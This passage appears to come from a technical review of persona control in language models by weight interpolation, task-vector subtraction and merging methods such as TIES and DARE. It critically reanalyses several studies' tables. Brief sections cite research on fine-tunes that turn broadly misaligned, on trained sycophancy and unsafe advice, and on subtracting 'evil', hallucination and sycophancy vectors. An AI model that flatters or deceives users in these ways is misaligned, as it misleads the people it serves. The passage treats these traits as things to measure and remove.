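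Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, combined the outputs of one model under two prompts, one describing a level of a Big Five trait and the other irrelevant to it (for example, that pineapple belongs on pizza). They compared averaging the probabilities with a contrastive method, which starts from one prompt's probabilities and exaggerates the difference between the two:

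$$P'(t) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(P_A(t) + \lambda\,(P_A(t) - P_B(t))\big).$$

They measured how well the model's questionnaire answers matched the intended personality as λ changed. Averaging "tended to jump between extremes", while the contrastive method gave a more gradual rise, so they used the contrastive method afterwards. The jumps are a little surprising, because averaging changes the probability of any single word linearly with λ. They could occur because the model commits to its early words, or because the temperature is low.

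### Learning the mix by trial and error

If equal steps in weights give unequal steps in persona, one solution is to learn which combination of weights gives each score. Chen and Pan did this with Fusian, a two-stage method.

In the first stage, they trained a rank-8 adapter on Qwen3-14B for one pole of a Myers-Briggs pair, such as Feeling rather than Thinking. They saved a checkpoint after every training step and gave each one the 50-item questionnaire. They discarded checkpoints from stretches where the score was unstable and kept ten with scores spread evenly over the range.

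In the second stage, a small network learned to mix the ten adapters. It takes a target such as 70% Feeling and produces ten non-negative mixing weights $w_i$ that sum to 1. The edit is

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{fused}} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\,\Delta\theta_i .$$

The mixed model then answers the questionnaire, and the network receives a reward that falls quickly as the score moves away from the target, plus a bonus if the score is within about one percentage point. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network over 20 rounds of 32 targets. This procedure does not require the trait to change evenly with the weights.

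Chen and Pan compared Fusian with prompts that state the target as a percentage, with the single checkpoint whose score was nearest to the target, and with scaling one personality vector as Sun and colleagues did. They measured the average error in percentage points and the correlation between target and score for all eight poles. Intuition was the hardest pole for Fusian.

| Method | Error, all poles | Correlation, all poles | Error, Intuition | Correlation, Intuition |
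|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt, GPT-5 mini | 14.97 | 0.35 | 15.38 | 0.67 |
| Same prompt, Qwen3-14B | 24.46 | 0.17 | 20.97 | −0.38 |
| Scaled personality vector | 11.36 | 0.62 | 16.93 | −0.15 |
| Nearest checkpoint | 10.18 | 0.69 | 13.81 | 0.54 |
| Fusian | 6.79 | 0.88 | 11.88 | 0.79 |

If the targets covered 0 to 100 evenly, a model that always scored 50 would have an error of 25, so the prompted Qwen model hardly responded to the requested number. Chen and Pan suggest that Intuition is hard because it is linguistically subtle. But the prompted GPT-5 mini had its second-highest correlation on Intuition, although its error there was slightly above its average, so some of the difficulty may come from Qwen3-14B or the training data.

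They also tested simpler versions of the method, apparently only on the Feeling pole. Replacing the learned network with linear interpolation between the two checkpoints nearest to the target raised the error from 4.95 to 10.02 and lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.53. Chen and Pan conclude from this that the relationship between weights and personality is complex and non-linear. Keeping the unstable checkpoints gave an error of 9.21, and using a reward that fell linearly gave 7.08.

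It may be, but another of their figures points to a different explanation. On Feeling, the nearest single checkpoint missed the target by 12.87 on average. That method picks the checkpoint whose score is closest to the target, without any interpolation. An error that large means either that the checkpoints left wide gaps in the range or that a checkpoint can score quite differently when retested. Either problem would also make interpolation between two checkpoints less accurate, even if the trait changed linearly between them. Testing each checkpoint several times would show how much of the error is noise.

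For a user who has botched a presentation, Chen and Pan print one reply at each of three Feeling levels. At 20%, the model analyses what went wrong. At 80%, it apologises and sends a hug. At 50%, it says that feeling bad is normal and suggests taking a break before reviewing the performance. That reads like a blend, but one reply per level can't rule out a mixture. The reward depends only on the total score, so it doesn't favour a blend over a mixture.

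### Why other sweeps looked straighter

Sun and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 when they scaled their own vectors, but the same method averaged 0.62 in Chen and Pan's comparison. The studies differ in at least three ways.

- **Model.** Sun and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Chen and Pan used Qwen3-14B and list the lack of other models as a limitation.
- **Trait scheme.** The Big Five and Myers-Briggs scales divide personality differently, and the training data differed too.
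- **Measure.** The Big Five score averages all the answers, while the Myers-Briggs percentage ignores neutral ones and can therefore swing more. Sun and colleagues also correlated the score with α, while Chen and Pan correlated it with a requested score.

Early saturation alone could explain part of the gap. If the scores at five evenly spaced strengths are 50, 90, 100, 100 and 100, the score never falls, but its correlation with strength is only 0.80. Saturation can't explain the −0.15 for Intuition, because a score that never falls as the target rises can't have a negative correlation with it. Either adding more of the vector sometimes weakened the trait, or noise in the test hid the trend. Giving both questionnaires to the same set of scaled models would separate the effect of the questionnaire from other causes.

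### Jumps during training

Chen and Pan's checkpoints also show that a trait can develop unevenly during training. The Feeling score was 61% after step 3 and 51% after step 6. It then rose to about 96% by step 38 and reached 100% at step 119. The early dip may partly reflect the questionnaire, since a barely trained adapter could give many neutral answers.

Other researchers have found sharper changes. Arnold and Lörch, in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, developed ways to detect rapid transitions as a model trained on narrowly harmful data becomes broadly misaligned. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes related work in which rank-1 adapters learned the misalignment direction within a narrow window of training steps.

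A jump during training doesn't imply a jump along the line between the starting and final models. The change in behaviour at each step is roughly

$$\text{change per step} = \text{change per unit of distance} \times \text{distance moved in that step}.$$

If the weights move a long way in a few steps, a trait can appear suddenly in training and still rise smoothly with α. The training path also bends, so the checkpoint halfway through training is generally not the model at α = 0.5. Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changed well after the peak in the gradient, which drives the size of the training steps. This suggests that the behaviour has something like a threshold and that fast movement isn't the whole explanation. One could check this by scoring blends of the first and last models to see whether behaviour changes as abruptly across them as it did across the checkpoints.

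### Persona rates on a common line

There is some regularity in how often fine-tuned models show a persona. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five chat models to give unsafe advice or to agree excessively with the user. Each model learned the persona on one subject, such as medicine, and then answered questions on others, such as home repairs. Across many learning rates, training lengths and other settings, the two rates fell close to a straight line after a probit transform:

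$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other subject}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained subject}}).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. Its shape is very similar to log-odds. With invented values of $a = -0.5$ and $b = 0.6$, rates of 10%, 50% and 98% on the trained subject would give 10%, 31% and 77% on the other.

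For each pair of subjects, models from different families fell on roughly the same line. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Fine-tuning only the last three layers gave a shallower line for unsafe advice, while weight decay and adapter rank hardly changed the slope.

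Mukherjee and colleagues changed behaviour by fine-tuning or, in one experiment, by adding vectors to activations, so none of these models was an interpolation. The line also relates one rate to another, so it would not show how either changes with α. Blends would fall on the same straight line whether both probit scores rose evenly with α or changed only between α = 0.49 and 0.51. At most, the line could predict a blend's persona rate on one subject from its rate on another.

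Mukherjee and colleagues also show how much a measured rate depends on the judge. On the same 547,156 answers, their main judging procedure labelled 25.4% unsafe and a stricter one labelled 4.3%, a difference of about 2 in log-odds. If a stricter judge lowered the log-odds by 2 at every strength, the curve −4 + 8α would become −6 + 8α. The α at which half the answers are judged in character would then rise from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the answers were the same.

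## Removing or reversing a trait by subtraction

Subtracting a weight difference is the same as scaling it by a negative α. People do it for three purposes, and success at one is only weak evidence of success at the others.

**Undoing a fine-tune.** Subtracting a fine-tune's own weight difference from it at full strength restores the starting weights exactly, since $\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \tau = \theta_{\text{start}}$. This always works, but anyone who has $\tau$ can usually just load the starting model. The useful case is a fine-tune that also learned something worth keeping. Suppose a company trains a model on its support transcripts, and the model picks up flattery along with the product knowledge. One weight difference now holds both, so the company has to estimate the flattery part from a separate fine-tune. If the estimate has cosine $c$ with the part to remove, even the best-scaled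 subtraction leaves $1 - c^2$ of that part's squared length. With $c = 0.3$, 91% stays. (Cosines are only a rough guide to behaviour, so the trait may change more than this suggests.)

**Lowering a trait the starting model already has.** A model may flatter users even though nobody deliberately trained it to. To reduce this, an engineer fine-tunes a copy to flatter more, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original, hoping that the original's flattery lies along the same direction. Ilharco and colleagues used this method to reduce toxicity in GPT-2 Large.

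**Producing the opposite trait** takes more than removing the original one, because introversion has its own characteristic behavior and is not just a lack of extraversion. A model that answers every personal question by pointing out that it is software shows no extraversion, but it isn't introverted either. A questionnaire may still give it the same low extraversion score as an introverted model.

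### Ten subtracted personality vectors

Sun and colleagues tried the third aim. They subtracted each of their ten personality vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at α = −1 and repeated the questionnaire interview:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
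| Low vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

They write that subtracting a high vector reduced the score and subtracting a low one increased it, which they take as confirmation that the vectors encode a direction along the trait. The table matches the claim about high vectors but contradicts the one about low vectors. After subtracting the low vector, the model scored below the original on all five traits. Extraversion hardly moved, but openness fell by 0.80 and neuroticism by 0.82.

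The discrepancy remains in the version published at EMNLP, which has the same table and sentence as the preprint. One of the rows could be wrong, or the sentence may refer to a comparison between the two edited models, since subtracting the low vector did leave a higher score than subtracting the high one on every trait. That is still evidence of a direction, but it is not a reversal, because subtracting the low-agreeableness vector lowered the agreeableness score from 4.24 to 3.60 instead of raising it.

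Subtracting the high vectors appears to work better, though the scores may overstate the effect. With the high-extraversion vector subtracted, the model scored 1.35 on extraversion, lower than the 1.95 of the model that Sun and colleagues had trained to be introverted. With the high-neuroticism vector subtracted, it scored 1.30 on neuroticism, against 2.20 for the model trained to be low in that trait. Disclaimers in the answers, such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", probably account for some of the low neuroticism score.

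Sun and colleagues argue that the disclaimers appear because all ten vectors share a component, so subtracting any of them removes some of the model's general ability to hold a natural conversation.

### Splitting the scores into two effects

A simple calculation shows how the shared component $p$ could produce the table. As before, the high vector is $p + h$ and the low vector $p - h$, where $h$ is the trait. Let $P$ be the change in score from subtracting $p$, and $H$ the change from adding $h$. If the effects add, then

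$$\text{subtracting high: } P - H, \qquad \text{subtracting low: } P + H .$$

For agreeableness, the two changes are 2.60 − 4.24 = −1.64 and 3.60 − 4.24 = −0.64. Their average is $P = -1.14$, and half the gap between them is $H = 0.50$. Subtracting the low vector pushes agreeableness up by 0.50 points, but losing the shared component lowers it by 1.14.

The top two rows below show this for every trait. The bottom two do the same for adding the vectors, using the fine-tuned models' own scores.

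| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting: shared effect | −1.38 | −0.66 | −0.75 | −1.14 | −1.05 |
| Subtracting: trait effect | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Adding: shared effect | −0.71 | −0.20 | +0.42 | −1.23 | +0.72 |
| Adding: trait effect | 1.47 | 1.44 | 1.27 | 1.68 | 1.09 |

In all five columns the shared effect of subtraction is larger than the trait effect, which is why no low vector raised its trait.

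The lower rows test the assumption that effects add, which holds poorly. The trait effect under subtraction is only 16% to 55% of its size under addition, whereas the two would be equal if effects added. The shared effect should also reverse exactly when the shared component is subtracted. It changes sign for extraversion and neuroticism, which fits a shared habit of talking like someone with feelings, since adding that habit would raise both scores and removing it would lower both. But openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness fall whether the component is added or subtracted. The original model was already near the top of the scale on openness and agreeableness, so almost any disturbance could lower them. The split into $P$ and $H$ therefore illustrates how a shared component can hide a trait, but its numbers can't be assumed to hold at other values of α.

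The remedy is to move the original model along the difference between the two vectors, $(p + h) - (p - h) = 2h$, which cancels the shared component $p$. On the illustrative figures, moving by half the difference would give an agreeableness score of 3.74 in one direction and 4.74 in the other. Wang and colleagues edited styles this way, but Sun and colleagues report no such edit for personality. The cancellation is complete only if $p$ is the same in both fine-tunes. If the low-agreeableness dialogues are shorter or ruder in ways unrelated to the trait, $p$ differs between the fine-tunes, and that difference stays in the edit.

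### Adapters that do reverse

*Persona Cartography* reports a much better reversal. Gemma-3-27B's replies become increasingly desperate when it works on a problem with no solution. Baines and colleagues put it through eight-turn conversations about impossible puzzles and had a judge rate the frustration in its replies. The neuroticism amplifier raised frustration and the suppressor lowered it. Multiplying each adapter's weight changes by −1 made the amplifier's effect similar to the suppressor's, and vice versa.

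The inverted suppressor provides stronger evidence than the inverted amplifier. The inverted amplifier could pass this test simply because it had lost the habit of expressing feelings, which would also make it sound less frustrated. That loss would poorly explain a model sounding *more* frustrated, which is also the direction in which Sun and colleagues' subtraction failed.

Several differences between the studies could account for the contrast:

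- **The training signal.** Imitating dialogues left Sun and colleagues' vectors with a large shared component, much of which Baines and colleagues' preference pairs cancel.
- **The measure.** One study rated self-descriptions in an interview, where a disclaimer changes the score directly. The other rated replies to a puzzle, where nobody asks the model about its feelings.
- **The room to move.** A model that already gets frustrated can become either calmer or worse. One that scores 4.24 out of 5 on agreeableness has little room above it.
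- **The model and the edit.** Gemma has more than three times as many weights as the Llama model, and Baines and colleagues found that larger models tolerated strong edits better. They also used low-rank adapters, where Sun and colleagues changed the full weights.

The training signal seems the most likely main cause, because it predicts the specific failure in Sun and colleagues' table. To settle the question, researchers would need to apply both recipes to the same model and give every subtracted version the same questionnaire.

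Baines and colleagues' adapters also contain a shared component, because their no-trait control affected frustration too. If each adapter combines a trait change, $h$ or $-h$, with a shared change $c$, the inverted amplifier is $-h - c$ and the suppressor is $-h + c$. To first order, their effects should differ by twice the control's effect. This gives a test that takes little compute for whether inverting an adapter is good enough or one needs to train an adapter for the opposite trait.

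*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space*, the unpublished draft on 134 adapters, has further evidence that reversal can work. It combined adapters from both ends of each trait into five directions, such as warmth and competence, and moved the original model both ways along each. At a strength of two adapters, a judge's scores moved the right way in all ten cases. On a scale of 1 to 7, however, competence fell by 3.5 when lowered and rose by only 0.7 when raised, which the draft attributes to the model's high starting score. Conscientiousness and intellect also fell whichever trait the edit was meant to lower, so taking away warmth made the model seem less capable as well as colder.

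### Subtracting evil, hallucination and sycophancy

In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) subtracted three harmful traits from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: evil, hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy. Because the unedited models score zero on evil in ordinary use, they tested the edited models with system prompts that induce the trait. They combined each of five such prompts with each of 20 questions and sampled ten answers to each combination. GPT-4.1 mini scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100.

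Three of the edits they compared bear directly on weight subtraction:

- **Single difference.** They fine-tuned the model on its own trait-showing answers and subtracted the weight difference.
- **Paired difference.** They fine-tuned one copy on answers with the trait and another on answers without it, then subtracted the gap between the two, multiplied by a factor of 4 to 18.
- **Rank-1 edit.** This is Perin and colleagues' own method, and it needs no fine-tuning. They find the average shift $s$ in a layer's activations between answers with and without the trait, scale it to length 1 and change the layer's weights by $\alpha\, s\, q^\top$. They construct $q$ from the layer's existing weights so that typical inputs have a positive product with it. Adding the edit then pushes the output towards the trait, and subtracting it pushes the output away.

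Each cell gives the remaining trait score, followed by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The unedited Llama scores 77% on GSM8K, and the unedited Qwen scores 79%.

| | Trait before | Single difference | Paired difference | Rank-1 edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95 | 9 / 76% | 2 / 77% | 0.5 / 77% |
| Llama, hallucination | 98 | 26 / 76% | 3 / **0.3%** | 2 / 79% |
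| Llama, sycophancy | 92 | 32 / 77% | 25 / 78% | 15 / 77% |
| Qwen, evil | 70 | 24 / 80% | 0 / **16%** | 0.2 / 78% |
| Qwen, hallucination | 80 | 34 / 77% | 0 / 75% | 0.1 / 73% |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 65 | 10 / 80% | 6 / 80% | 3 / 79% |

Subtracting the single differences left the most of the trait behind but did little damage. Subtracting the paired differences removed more of the trait, but in two cases it destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic. These results count against the idea that pairing makes subtraction cleaner. The large multipliers may have contributed to the damage, since they also amplify any mismatch between the two fine-tunes. They don't fully explain it, because the largest multiplier, 18, was used for the Qwen hallucination edit, where the model lost only four points. Perin and colleagues also chose every setting for how well it *raised* the trait and then flipped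 the sign, so a smaller multiplier might have removed the trait without the damage.

General knowledge scores gave little warning. The Llama model that could no longer do arithmetic still scored 64% on MMLU, down from 68%.

Qwen's evil score averaged 24, with a standard deviation of 34 across prompts. Perin and colleagues describe a nearly two-peaked pattern at such middling averages, in which some prompts still draw out the trait strongly and others hardly at all, so the average doesn't mean that the model became mildly evil. Partial removal, like a midpoint between two models, can produce a mixture of strong and weak expressions of the trait.

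### Removing the trait or removing obedience to the prompt

The rank-1 edits look nearly perfect in the table, but two further results make their success harder to interpret. The first is that subtracting one trait can also reduce others. Subtracting hallucination from Qwen also cut evil from 70 to 0.02 and sycophancy from 65 to 7. On Llama, the same edit cut evil from 95 to 26, but subtracting evil barely changed hallucination, which went from 98 to 94.

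Perhaps a model that makes things up less is also less willing to be cruel. A simpler explanation is that all three tests use a system prompt that tells the model to misbehave, so an edit that weakens the prompt's influence would lower all three scores. Giving the edited models a harmless character prompt, such as one for a cheerful pirate, would help distinguish between these explanations.

The second result comes from tests outside the original set-up. Subtracting sycophancy from Llama cut its score on the prompted questions from 92 to 15. Perin and colleagues also used existing tests of whether a model sides with a user's stated opinions. On those tests, the score fell from 95.3 to 92.1 for questions about language technology, from 91.2 to 88.2 for philosophy and from 83.5 to 75.3 for politics. The scales differ, so the drops aren't strictly comparable, but the edit seems to have removed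 most of the model's willingness to flatter on instruction and left most of its ordinary flattery in place. The smaller drops are the relevant ones for the second aim, lowering a trait the model already has.

When Perin and colleagues subtracted all three single differences from Llama at once, GSM8K accuracy fell to 33% and MMLU to 60%. Hallucination, which had been 26 after its own subtraction, went back up to 45. This might be expected if the three differences share a component, because the edit would remove it three times. Qwen still scored 74% on GSM8K after the same subtraction, so the damage is not inevitable. Applying the three rank-1 edits together left Llama's benchmark scores intact, but the coherence of its answers in the sycophancy test fell to 61 out of 100.

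### Subtracting only the part that is unique

In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) tested the shared-component account more directly. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on toxic text and collected seven other fine-tunes of the same model from Hugging Face, on subjects such as physics and ancient Rome. They wanted to subtract only the part of the toxic weight difference that the other fine-tunes did not share.

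For each layer, the method works as follows:

1. Find the directions in which each weight difference can change the layer's output. If the columns of $U_i$ are these directions, $P_i = U_iU_i^\top$ is the projection onto them.
2. Multiply the projections of all the fine-tunes. A direction that all of them share passes through unchanged and has an eigenvalue of 1, while a direction that one of them lacks shrinks.
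3. Count directions with eigenvalues above 0.85 as shared, and remove them from the toxic difference.
4. Subtract what remains from the original model.

They measured toxicity on two sets of prompts and ability on four control benchmarks:

| | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Average of control benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole difference subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
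| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 to 34.7 |

Subtracting the unique part removed more toxicity and reduced ability less. Damirchi and colleagues argue that the ordinary method works worse because it also subtracts the shared component, which contains general ability, and this ability starts to decline before α is large enough to remove the toxicity. Their sweeps are consistent with this explanation. As the subtraction got stronger, ability declined more slowly when they had used more fine-tunes to identify the shared part, and fastest when they had used only two.

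This method needs no fine-tune towards the opposite trait, which is convenient for traits like toxicity that have no obvious opposite. But it can only identify what a vector shares with the other fine-tunes in the collection. A physics fine-tune has probably not learned to chat in the first person about its feelings, so it can't help identify that habit in a personality vector. For persona work, the collection should include other personas trained with the same recipe. Nobody in these studies has tried that on the ten personality vectors, and it is unknown how large the benefit would be on a model newer than Llama-2-7B.

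### Checking whether a removal was clean

The first decision is how much to subtract. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) uses a sensible rule for deleting one skill from a robot-control model while keeping the others. The rule is to find the smallest α at which the robot always fails the unwanted task, then favor the setting with the best average on the control tasks. For a persona, a trait score of zero is often the wrong target. If a model trained for low neuroticism scores 2.20, a subtracted model that scores 1.30 has probably lost something besides neuroticism.

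At the chosen strength, these checks would have caught the problems described above:

| Check | Sign that the removal was not clean |
|---|---|
| Test with and without a prompt that asks for the trait | The trait disappears on request but persists in ordinary use |
| Subtract a no-trait control adapter at the same α | The control lowers the score nearly as much |
| Count disclaimers and refusals | The score is low because the model says it has no feelings |
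| Give a harmless character prompt | The model no longer takes on any character |
| Score the other traits | Conscientiousness or warmth falls too |
| Set mathematics problems and read long answers | Multiple-choice scores hold while worked answers fail |
| Look at each prompt separately | A low average hides a few prompts that still bring out the trait in full |

Testing for a reversal also requires a comparison with a model trained towards the opposite trait. The two models should get similar scores, and a judge who doesn't know which model wrote which answer should have trouble telling them apart. If an inverted extraversion adapter matched a trained introvert's score by giving curt, impersonal replies, the judge would easily distinguish them.

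## Combining several traits in one model

Most characters worth building have several traits. Even with only a high and a low setting for each of the Big Five, there are 32 possible profiles, and fine-tuning a model for each one is expensive. Weight arithmetic could in principle build all 32 from ten fine-tunes, one for each setting of each trait. This is difficult because the combined edits change many of the same weights, and every trait has to show in the same answers.

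### Three ways to combine two weight differences

Suppose that two persona fine-tunes changed four weights by

$$\tau_A = (0.6,\ 0.5,\ -0.1,\ 0.3), \qquad \tau_B = (0.4,\ -0.3,\ 0.5,\ 0.1).$$

Plain addition gives (1.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4). At the second weight, B cancels more than half of A's change.

*TIES-Merging* (2023) tries to prevent such losses by removing small changes, which are often noise, and by resolving disagreements over sign. The method has four steps, which *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) sets out:

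1. **Trim.** Set the smallest changes in each vector to zero. Removing one in four leaves (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0.3) and (0.4, −0.3, 0.5, 0).
2. **Settle the sign.** Add the trimmed vectors and note the sign of each total. The totals are 1.0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so every sign is positive.
3. **Merge the changes that agree.** At each weight, average only the changes with the winning sign. B's −0.3 drops out, and the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3).
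4. **Scale.** Multiply the result by a coefficient and add it to the starting weights.

The averaging in step 3 keeps a shared conversational style from growing stronger as more personas are merged. A change that both fine-tunes made counts twice under addition but only once under TIES. However, averaging also weakens a trait's own change wherever other vectors happen to shift the weights in the same direction.

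DARE (short for "drop and rescale") comes from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*. It deletes each change at random with probability $p$ and multiplies the survivors by $1/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.5$, the survivors double. One draw might keep A's first and fourth changes and B's second and third:

$$(1.2,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.6) + (0,\ -0.6,\ 1.0,\ 0) = (1.2,\ -0.6,\ 1.0,\ 0.6).$$

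The opposite draw gives (0.8, 1.0, −0.2, 0.2). The two draws average to (1.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the same as plain addition. With four weights the outcome depends heavily on chance, but a layer of a language model adds up thousands of such changes, so most of the random errors cancel. Yu and colleagues could delete 90% or even 99% of a fine-tune's changes without affecting the model's abilities. One can then combine the thinned vectors by addition or TIES.

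### Five traits at once

Sun and colleagues built all 32 profiles by combining five personality vectors, one per trait, with the same coefficient for each. They did this with coefficients of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which made 128 models. For each trait they calculated the correlation between the intended strength and the measured score. The table gives the average correlation over the five traits, first for the questionnaire interview (BFI) and then for the word counts in a 300-word self-introduction. The prompts listed five adjectives per trait.

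| | Llama, BFI | Llama, words | Qwen, BFI | Qwen, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective prompt | 0.834 | 0.289 | 0.883 | 0.364 |
| Neuron editing | 0.429 | 0.209 | 0.327 | 0.231 |
| Addition | 0.575 | 0.180 | 0.548 | 0.192 |
| Addition + DARE | 0.646 | 0.304 | 0.613 | 0.242 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.209 | 0.313 | 0.103 |
| TIES + DARE | 0.623 | 0.282 | 0.608 | 0.248 |

The correlation was above 0.9 for a single trait. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop when traits are combined to interference, because all ten vectors overlap (their cosines are above 0.3).

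That may be right, but the single-trait sweep went up to 2.0, while the merges stopped at 0.4, and the same amount of scatter lowers a correlation more over a narrower range. If the single-trait scores follow a straight line with random scatter, and the correlation is 0.9 over the whole range from −2 (the low vector at its largest setting) to 2, then it would be only 0.43 over the settings used in the merges. If the 0.9 instead describes each vector's sweep separately, it would be 0.70. The observed 0.575 falls between the two, so the drop alone is poor evidence of interference. Sweeping single vectors from 0.1 to 0.4 would give a fair comparison.

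The comparison with prompting has a similar problem, because a user can prompt for someone "very" extraverted, whereas no vector in a five-trait merge went above 40% of its trained strength. Prompting was still much better at producing the five requested questionnaire scores.

### Why DARE helped

DARE raised the questionnaire correlation with both merging methods on both models, so the improvement is probably real. With plain addition on Llama, the gain came mostly from neuroticism (0.42 to 0.56) and agreeableness (0.53 to 0.64), while openness did not improve. With TIES on the same model, openness rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.56.

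Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced overlap between vectors when changes are deleted at random. At their drop rate of 0.5, a cosine of 0.3 does fall to about 0.15, but this is because rescaling makes each vector about 1.4 times longer. The dot product stays the same on average, as does the second-order cross term that produces interference, so something else must account for at least part of the gain.

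One possible explanation is tuning, since Sun and colleagues tried five drop rates and compared the resulting correlations between coefficients and personality scores, while plain addition had no drop rate to tune. Rounding may also have contributed. They trained in bfloat16, a number format with two or three significant digits, in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If they also stored the merged models this way, a change of 0.00005 to a weight near 0.02 would be lost, while DARE's doubled change of 0.0001 would be rounded up. Fine-tuning changes are typically within 0.002, according to Yu and colleagues, so multiplying them by 0.1 could well make many of them too small to register. Merging at higher precision would show whether rounding matters.

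TIES did no better than plain addition on Llama and much worse on Qwen. The component shared by the trait vectors may be the cause. Suppose all five vectors share a change of +0.2 at some weight, and one trait also requires a change of −0.5 there. That trait's vector then has a value of −0.3 at this weight, while the other four have +0.2. The total is positive, so TIES discards the −0.3, including the change specific to that trait. Plain addition would have kept it. This doesn't explain why TIES did much worse only on Qwen.

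The ranking of methods is different when the aim is to preserve skills. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) merged four adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the result on school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). A naive merge cut GSM8K accuracy from 70.7% to 60.3% and HumanEval from 62.8% to 44.5%. TIES, and addition with a coefficient of 0.5, kept GSM8K within a standard error of the original and preserved HumanEval best. DARE reduced both scores substantially. Including one defective adapter increased the naive merge's GSM8K loss from 10.5 to 21.7 points, which is a good reason to test each adapter alone before merging it.

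A model merged to be both extraverted and conscientious has to show both traits in the same reply, whereas a mathematics edit mainly has to work on mathematics questions and a programming edit on code. A method that keeps skills from disturbing each other may therefore still combine traits poorly.

### Why the text scores rank the methods differently

In Llama's self-introductions, addition with DARE scored slightly higher than the adjective prompts (0.304 to 0.289). This gap is too small to mean much, because with 128 models a single correlation of about 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.08. The prompts still scored higher on Qwen.

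Prompting drops sharply, from 0.834 on the questionnaire to 0.289 in the text, probably because the prompt and the questionnaire use similar language. If the prompt describes the model as talkative, the model can easily repeat that description when asked whether it is talkative. A self-introduction doesn't involve that question, so the model may describe its hobbies instead. Fine-tuning on dialogues changes the model's phrasing more directly.

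Results from a second set of prompts support this account. When Sun and colleagues replaced the adjectives with detailed descriptions of each trait, Qwen's questionnaire correlation rose from 0.88 to 0.92, but its word-count correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.19. The more explicit prompts improved the model's self-descriptions but did not make its wording fit the trait better.

All of the text correlations are low. Even a correlation of 0.304 means that the intended strength accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the word-count score. Some of this weakness comes from the word categories, which are a crude measure, but these results can't show that a reader would recognise the intended five-trait character from a page of its writing.

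### Pairs of trait adapters

The adapters in *Persona Cartography* combine "approximately additively", according to its abstract. Two experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give an idea of what this covers.

The first merged model combined the conscientiousness suppressor with the extraversion amplifier. The two targeted traits changed much as they did separately, while the other three Big Five traits were harder to predict.

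Some of that unpredictability may come from the judge's scale, which runs from −4 to 4. The unedited model scores 2 on openness, so its score can rise by only 2 points but fall by 6. If each of two adapters raised openness by 1.5 points on its own, their sum would predict a score of 5, which is above the scale's maximum. The combined model would then seem to show interference even if the adapters' effects on the model itself added perfectly.

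In the second experiment, Baines and colleagues combined the openness and neuroticism amplifiers across a grid of strengths, using negative multiples of the same adapters to go below zero. The judge scored both traits at each point. If the two edits are independent, each trait's score depends only on that trait's setting, and the results came fairly close to this. A grid is a harder test than a single pair because interference grows with the product of the two strengths, so it should be most visible in the corners.

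Two adapters for each of five traits make 40 possible pairs across different traits, and these experiments cover only a few of them. Baines and colleagues judged another pair, the agreeableness and conscientiousness amplifiers, by its effect on refusals. Their training recipe may explain their better result, since its preference pairs cancel much of the shared component, but they also combined two adapters where Sun and colleagues combined five vectors, and they looked at shifts in scores instead of correlations. Running the 32-profile experiment with the adapters would allow a direct comparison.

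### Mixing styles by averaging

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis combined their five writing styles by averaging. For each style $i$, they first chose a point $\alpha_i$ between the low and high fine-tunes, which gives a set of weights $\theta_{\alpha_i}$. They then took a weighted average:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_{\alpha_i}, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1 .$$

The setting $\alpha_i$ controls how polite or humorous model $i$ is, and the mixing weight $\lambda_i$ sets how much of that model goes into the merge. When five styles are mixed equally, each contributes a fifth of its weight change.

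Raising $\alpha_i$ consistently raised the score for style $i$, and a larger $\lambda_i$ made the effect stronger. The scores for the other four styles changed little. Most three-way mixes, which varied the proportions of three styles while keeping each style's setting fixed, also showed little entanglement.

Humour, formality and simplicity were an exception. Some fine-tunes for other styles also raised the humour score, and the most neutral model was a mixture rather than one of the three separate models. Still, the scores behaved as expected until the correlated style's mixing weight passed about 0.4 to 0.6. An equal three-way mix, with weights of 0.33, is below that range.

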